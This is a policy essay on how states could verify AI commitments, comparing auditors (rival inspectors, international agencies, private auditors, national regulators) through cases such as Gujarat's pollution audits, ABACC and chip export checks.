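- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

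Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false figures were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, because they risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for large violations.

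The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules received all of them together. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, outside the random design, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also explain why the parts may depend on each other. Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Repeat readings are a weaker deterrent if auditors can still win contracts by being known as lenient. And even an honest auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

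The results are limited because around 30% of the plants in both groups submitted no audit report and the experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Too few auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. If a thorough audit took 30 specialists, auditing the six companies in the White House accord would occupy 180, and other specialists would have to repeat the checks. A random draw from three or four qualified organisations would still prevent a company from picking its favourite, but it would do less to prevent collusion, because the same few auditors and companies would meet repeatedly.

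In Gujarat, people from colleges that never competed for the same audits repeated the readings. States verifying AI commitments could do likewise by giving the second check to a government institute or a foreign team. Technicians could do the simpler checks, as in an international inspectorate, leaving the small pool of evaluators free for the rest.

Repeat checks also work best when the question has a definite answer. Two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, and two teams counting the same chips should agree almost exactly, but they may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous. If their pay depended on matching each other, they might report whatever they expected the other team to say. Regulators should therefore base pay on facts such as chip counts, rerun work and whether the developer ran the agreed tests, not on broader judgements.

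A factory's emissions may be similar ten days after an audit, but a developer can change a model within hours. The second team would therefore have to examine the same committed version of the model as the first.

### When the government protects its companies

The reforms in Gujarat depended on a regulator that wanted accurate reports and could punish the violations they revealed. A government helping its companies to cheat could rig every part of the system. It could license friendly auditors, fix the random draw, pay bonuses for silence and tell the second team what to find.

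Such a government may only want a national champion to succeed, and need not be involved in a secret weapons project. For decades, other countries largely accepted the American regulator's certification of American aircraft, and that regulator delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two 737 MAX airliners then crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again. Other countries knew something was wrong because of the crashes, but they would have no such warning of a secret training run.

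Only checks that foreigners control protect against a dishonest regulator. Suppose the illustrative state's regulator audits all 50 sites and a foreign team repeats a random 20% of the audits, as in Gujarat. The team visits ten sites. If the regulator has covered up violations at seven sites, the team has an 81% chance of visiting at least one of them. If it has covered up violations at only one, the chance falls to 20%. Ten direct inspections would give the same odds, because the regulator's 50 reports add nothing when it is lying.

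Foreign partners could take over other parts of the system without seeing more secrets. They could run the lottery that assigns auditors to companies, and a joint fund could pay the fees. Auditors could send their signed results to both governments simultaneously, so the host could not edit them first. But the auditors would still be citizens of the host country, and would face the same risk of prosecution as a whistleblower if they exposed a secret state project.

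Laws would also have to change before foreign teams could repeat the checks. China requires companies to keep important data in the country and to pass a security review before sending it abroad. American export controls and reviews of foreign investment can block Chinese access to AI technology and data. A treaty could create exceptions for a few named inspectors working in secure rooms, but each government would still have to admit its rival's experts.

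## Choosing the arrangement for a given commitment

Governments choosing an auditor can start with what earlier governments chose. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 5% of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensor networks, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

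Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent here for giving a many-state AI treaty its own inspectorate. But the figures record what governments agreed to, not how many violations the inspectors caught. The choices were also not independent, since the START treaties reused the INF Treaty's method. A database of treaties also omits negotiations that failed over inspections, such as the 1963 talks between Washington and Moscow on banning underground tests. The figures show which arrangements governments are used to, but they don't show which works best. Familiarity still matters in a negotiation, because officials find a familiar arrangement easier to defend at home.

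### A rival or a third party

In a brief comparison of the two main options, Baker and colleagues say that a prover can more easily trust a third party to act in good faith, and not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up and be less effective, particularly because it lacks a major state's intelligence services. States could narrow that gap by sharing intelligence.

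Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer checking directly, because it gives them more reliable information. They expect provers to prefer a domestic regulator as an intermediary, because it can shield their most valuable secrets. Two rivals bound by the same rule are each both verifier and prover, so each will want to inspect the other directly but be inspected through its own regulator. Researchers have studied the verification tools in much more detail than how rivals would resolve this conflict. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces the rules properly at home.

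The comparison below therefore rests mainly on the record of each arrangement, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Auditor | Speed | Detection | Leakage | Credibility to outsiders | Durability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other state | Months after signing | Strongest, because intelligence can guide visits | Highest, and to a rival | Low, unless the host signs the same findings | Can end when relations break down | Modest for two states, steep for many |
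| International organisation | Years | Good at declared sites, weak at hidden ones | Moderate, but one break-in could expose every member | Highest | Survives many quarrels, but not a host's refusal | Shared, but members can freeze the budget |
| Private auditor | Months, if enough auditors exist | Good against a company, poor against its government | Low | Depends on who assigns and pays the auditor | Lasts as long as the contract or the law behind it | From $300,000 to several million dollars per company |
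| National regulator | Quick where the law exists | Good against a company, worthless against its own government | Lowest | Low, unless foreigners repeat some checks | Lasts as long as the domestic law | Falls mostly on the host |

The choice depends most on who would break the commitment. Partner states mainly need to check the national regulator if companies would break it on their own, but they need their own checks if the government would.

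The choice also depends on the number of members, because the number of mutual inspections grows quickly as states join, and on how much harm a single missed violation could do. Governments that can correct a mistake afterwards can accept weaker detection in return for better secrecy or lower cost. They have less room to do so if one undetected training run could give a rival a lasting advantage.

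### Arrangements that combine auditors

Argentina and Brazil have combined bilateral and international inspection for more than thirty years. In 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that led to informal meetings of technical experts, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. Elected presidents expanded these contacts from 1985. Nuclear Engineering International dates the start of reciprocal inspections to a joint declaration in November 1990. The next year the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). They also signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that took effect in March 1994.

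The Argentine and Brazilian governments supply ABACC's inspectors, who are not permanent staff, and each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The inspectors therefore come from the neighbour with the most reason to look carefully, but they report to a joint agency. The IAEA takes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes how the two agencies plan equipment purchases together and share instruments under about forty sets of common procedures. This reduces the cost of checking everything twice.

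In 2020, despite the pandemic, ABACC carried out 114 inspections in a system of about 75 facilities. The inspections took 889 inspector-days, including preparation and follow-up, or about eight inspector-days each. At the same rate, the illustrative state's 50 data centres would need 76 inspections and roughly 590 inspector-days a year, the work of three or four people. Checking computation would take additional specialists and equipment, but a lack of inspectors would not be the main obstacle.

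Marzo and colleagues work for ABACC and report how much it inspected, but not what violations it found. Argentina and Brazil also had friendly leaders who had already decided to open their programmes to each other. The United States and China are much further apart politically. Still, the arrangement has lasted. ABACC trained ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026 and hosted the 24th meeting of the four-party liaison committee in November.

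The order in which Argentina and Brazil built their inspection system may be more useful to AI negotiators than ABACC, the agency that runs it. The two countries began with each other and brought in the IAEA while their own system was still new. The four-party agreement requires the IAEA to work in a way that lets it verify ABACC's findings, so the IAEA did not have to replace the bilateral system. Two AI powers could likewise start with mutual visits and include a clause in their first agreement allowing a neutral body to repeat the measurements later. This would be easier if they used open record formats from the start.

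Baker and colleagues suggest a smaller step, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A Chinese office might send Brazilian or Swiss interviewers to an American laboratory. The host might worry less about its engineers being recruited, and the office could still use Chinese intelligence to decide whom to question. But a single government would pay the interviewers, so other states would have little reason to treat their findings as neutral.

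States can also give intelligence to a neutral inspectorate, as the United States did with its satellite images of North Korea. The UNSCOM scandal suggests that intelligence should go only to the inspectorate, not back to governments. A government could name a suspected site and later learn whether the inspectors found a violation, but not receive their notes. The inspectorate would also need to record how often each government's tips proved wrong, because a state could use false tips to harass a rival.

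States can also combine auditors by installing equipment from each. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of putting three recording systems on the same network, one from the prover, one from the verifier and one from a credible third party. All three should calculate the same hashes, so a mismatch would alert everyone. The third system would give other governments some basis for deciding which one failed when the prover and verifier blame each other's equipment.

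### A two-state limit on large training runs

Suppose the illustrative state and one rival both promise not to do a training run above 10^27 operations without prior tests. Either government might cheat, so a domestic regulator is not enough. The four claims need different tools, which different people can operate.

| Claim to check | Main tools | Who should do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of declared work are accurate | Network taps and reruns of a random sample | Both states' engineers, in a neutral data centre |
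| Declared work follows the rule | Sealed tests of any model approaching the limit | The neutral centre's machines, using the rival's questions |
| Declared chips do no other work | Power meters and compute accounting | The rival's inspectors |
| There are no hidden clusters | Chip register, suppliers' records, satellites and informants | The rival's inspectors and intelligence services |

Bilateral inspection is the better choice here mainly because of the hidden clusters. Suppose, using invented figures, that checks at declared sites catch 90% of violations. The rival, using its intelligence services, would have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, while an international inspectorate would have a 20% chance. A cheating government would therefore choose a hidden site. At the 25% deterrence threshold worked out earlier, only the rival would deter it.

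A rival can also keep some of its methods secret. Baker and colleagues think verifiers should perhaps publish some technical details, so outsiders can look for flaws, and conceal others, so a cheat cannot prepare for every check. An international body would find it harder to keep its methods secret because all its members would want to know how they work.

The arrangement will probably fail through a dispute over access, as New START did, before either side proves a violation. A postponed visit is a poor warning because, with 18 visits a year, visits are 20 days apart on average, and the illustrative state could finish a forbidden run in 12 days if it used all its declared chips. The first reliable sign would be missing data, for example if taps at several sites stopped sending hashes on the same day. The agreement should require an explanation within a day or two and allow an immediate visit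 if none comes.

To discourage states from quitting, Harack and colleagues suggest that each gradually move some of its chips to data centres in neutral countries, in step with the other. A state that quit would risk losing those chips. If the illustrative state moved 5% of its chips, it would have 50,000 abroad, worth $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. That is too little to stop a government that expects a decisive advantage, but it might discourage one that is merely annoyed. Inspectors could also check the work inside those data centres, so fewer secret files would have to be moved.

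Two governments in a hurry might reject this careful design. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes much further and proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and computing logs, question employees, and use AI systems to search the records. This would let them check compliance with rules that a compute limit cannot express, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own.

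Whole-lab inspection would leak trade secrets, and the proposal's defence is that states can already steal them through bribed employees and cyberattacks, so inspection would change little. If that is right, governments can tolerate more transparency than most designs assume. But an inspector with permission to read everything would get a complete and current copy of a company's work, whereas a thief gets only part of it and may lose access at any time. Inspection is also strongest against companies, because a cheating government could put its secret project in a military data centre. The inspectors would then depend again on chip records, which do not yet cover all existing chips. Whole-lab inspection makes most sense as an emergency measure, after an accident has made both governments fear the technology more than they value their secrets.

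The case for an international inspectorate is stronger if the two governments would share intelligence with it. In the invented example, suppose the rival's intelligence services could find half of all hidden sites and passed on three-fifths of those they found. Combined with the inspectorate's independent searches, these leads would raise the chance of detection from 20% to 44%, well above the threshold. Other countries would also find the results more credible, and the inspectors might keep working through a dispute between the two powers. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether intelligence agencies would hand over their best leads within days, and their habit of protecting sources suggests they often would not.

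### A many-state rule on tests before release

Now suppose 30 states agree that no developer may release a leading AI model until it has run agreed tests on the model and dealt with any serious failure. This promise is easier to check because a public release is hard to hide, so inspectors do not have to search for secret data centres. They need to know that the developer tested the right model, that the results are genuine, and that users receive the model that passed.

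Confidential tests and later reruns of a sample of answers can establish all three. Companies are the most likely to cheat, so national regulators should enforce the rule, with private auditors doing some of the work. A small international secretariat should write the tests, keep the questions secret and repeat some of the regulators' checks.

States would then accept one another's results. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes agreements under which partner countries recognise a system that one of them has certified. It places the necessary verification systems in the third phase of its plan, two to four years after the start. It also argues that governments should build checks into mutual recognition from the beginning, because goodwill may not last. Its example is telecommunications, where engineers moved from trusting other networks to checking them after Edward Snowden revealed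 American surveillance in 2013.

Recognition greatly reduces the number of tests. If developers released 60 such models a year and each of the 30 states tested every one, that would take 1,800 tests. If each model's home regulator tested it and the secretariat repeated a random 20% of the tests, the total would be 72. If a regulator wrongly passed five models, there would be a 67% chance that the secretariat retested at least one of them. If it wrongly passed only one, the chance would fall to 20%, but other states could still examine that model once it was on sale.

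That second chance comes too late if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The secretariat should repeat the tests on every open-weight model before release. The rule also doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. States that worry about those models need a rule on development, which requires more intrusive checks.

The most likely failure is that governments gradually compete with each other by becoming more lenient. A government that wants to attract developers or help a national champion could approve weak tests. The first sign might be that a country's models often pass by a narrow margin, much as the false readings in Gujarat often fell just inside the limit. The secretariat should look for this pattern, and for models that do clearly worse when someone else repeats the test. Developers moving their applications to one country would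 be another warning, though they might just prefer a faster office.

China already requires registration and testing. The Carnegie Endowment describes this system as flexible and constantly evolving, and says that China built it without dramatically slowing innovation. American testing is still voluntary, so Congress would have to pass more new legislation, but other members would want China's reviews to cover dangerous abilities as well as content. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity for verification together, which could give the secretariat its first staff and methods.

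Some governments may prefer an international body that runs every test itself. It would apply one standard, which removes the incentive for leniency, and make better use of the few people who can evaluate leading models. The test questions would also be less likely to leak to developers than if thirty regulators held copies. The argument is strong where members' regulators are weak or distrusted. But such a body would take years to build, and developers would have to trust it with every unreleased model. Even *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which favours an international AI agency, leaves trial data-centre audits until the fifth phase of its plan.

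The secretariat can get much of the benefit by sending encrypted questions to sealed machines that the national regulators host. The regulators would never see the questions, and the models would stay in their own countries. A member without a competent regulator could ask the secretariat to run the tests.

### Chips sold abroad on conditions of use

The third commitment binds only one side. Suppose an American company sells 20,000 chips to a data centre in Southeast Asia. The buyer promises to keep the chips there, not to rent large blocks of them to customers from an embargoed country, and not to let anyone use them in a training run above 10^27 operations. If the buyer breaks a promise, the seller's government can block the next shipment. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on use could replace some blanket export bans, which gives the buyer another reason to cooperate.

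The compute limit is the easiest of these promises to check. At the speed assumed for the illustrative state, 20,000 chips would need about 19 months to perform 10^27 operations. The buyer could break the limit sooner only by combining these chips with others elsewhere, and a tap or a bandwidth limit on the site's external connections would make that much harder.

The other promises need different evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that governments could introduce within about a year, seven of which illustrate this.

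| Check | What it can show | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are there | High | High |
| Random return requests | Whether the chips are nearby | High | Fairly high |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | High | Low |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Whether the chips appear to be there | Medium | Fairly high |
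| Checks on the customer's identity and owners | Who is buying | Medium | Low |
| Audit of computing capacity sold by a cloud provider | How much each customer can use | Medium | Fairly high |
| Comparison of declared use with the customer's business | Whether the stated use is plausible | Low | Low |

The only highly rated checks are those on the chips' location. Checks on how customers use the chips rate medium at best, so a seller can enforce limits on location much sooner than limits on use. A condition that the buyer may only run trained models would be even harder to enforce. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three thresholds, one of which such a check would have to meet: account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or reduce hidden content in the outputs below 0.01%. The paper reports no known demonstration that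 had met any of them.

Random return requests are the least familiar method. The US government would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to an embassy or another approved office. If 10% of the 20,000 chips had gone missing, a request for 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The burden is tolerable, since a site this size already replaces about 90 chips a year at the failure rate Avellar and Grunewald cite. The deadline should be 24 hours, because smuggled chips in southern China are only a few hours' flight from Singapore, and 48 hours might be enough to bring a few back.

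Accredited private auditors are the best choice for the routine checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, is short of money and staff. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully fix this. Exporters are poor judges of their own customers, because American law generally does not hold a chipmaker responsible for what a reseller does unless the chipmaker knew of the plan. No accreditation system for these auditors exists yet. The bureau could create one modeled on the reformed Gujarat audits, with its own staff repeating some visits.

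A weaker system is quite possible, because the draft Chip Security Act, as Newsroom America describes it, could also accept attestations from companies. An attestation costs almost nothing, but it is only the company's word. Location signals are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips.

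Smuggling is the failure with the longest record. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, they filled a site with non-working replicas carrying the right labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Auditors should therefore switch machines on and verify the chips' identities cryptographically. The first sign of smuggling would be chips that stop answering location signals or answer late.

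As location checks improve, cheats will have more reason to leave the chips in place and rent them to a forbidden customer over the internet. The US government has begun to respond with a November rule that, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The early sign of forbidden renting would be a customer whose computing bill is far too large for its known business, such as a new trading company that rents 5,000 chips. Auditors can find such customers by comparing the provider's sales records with the site's power use and the customers' company filings.

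The host country has a serious case for doing the checking itself. The data centre is on its territory, its courts can force the owner to open its records, and its government may see American auditors as commercial spies. Avellar and Grunewald accept that tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A host that wants more chips also has a reason to protect its reputation. But the host may earn a great deal from the data centre and may not mind who rents it. A sensible compromise is to have a host official accompany the auditor and to give both governments the same report at the same time.

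Licences built into the chips could eventually replace many of these visits. Harack and colleagues compare systems controlled by the owner, systems controlled by the other side, and systems that divide the keys among several parties. If every key holder must agree, each has a veto. Instead, the buyer, the seller's government and a neutral body could hold one key each, with any two enough to renew a licence. The American government could not then shut down a foreign data centre alone, and a buyer caught smuggling could not keep its chips running without the neutral body's help.
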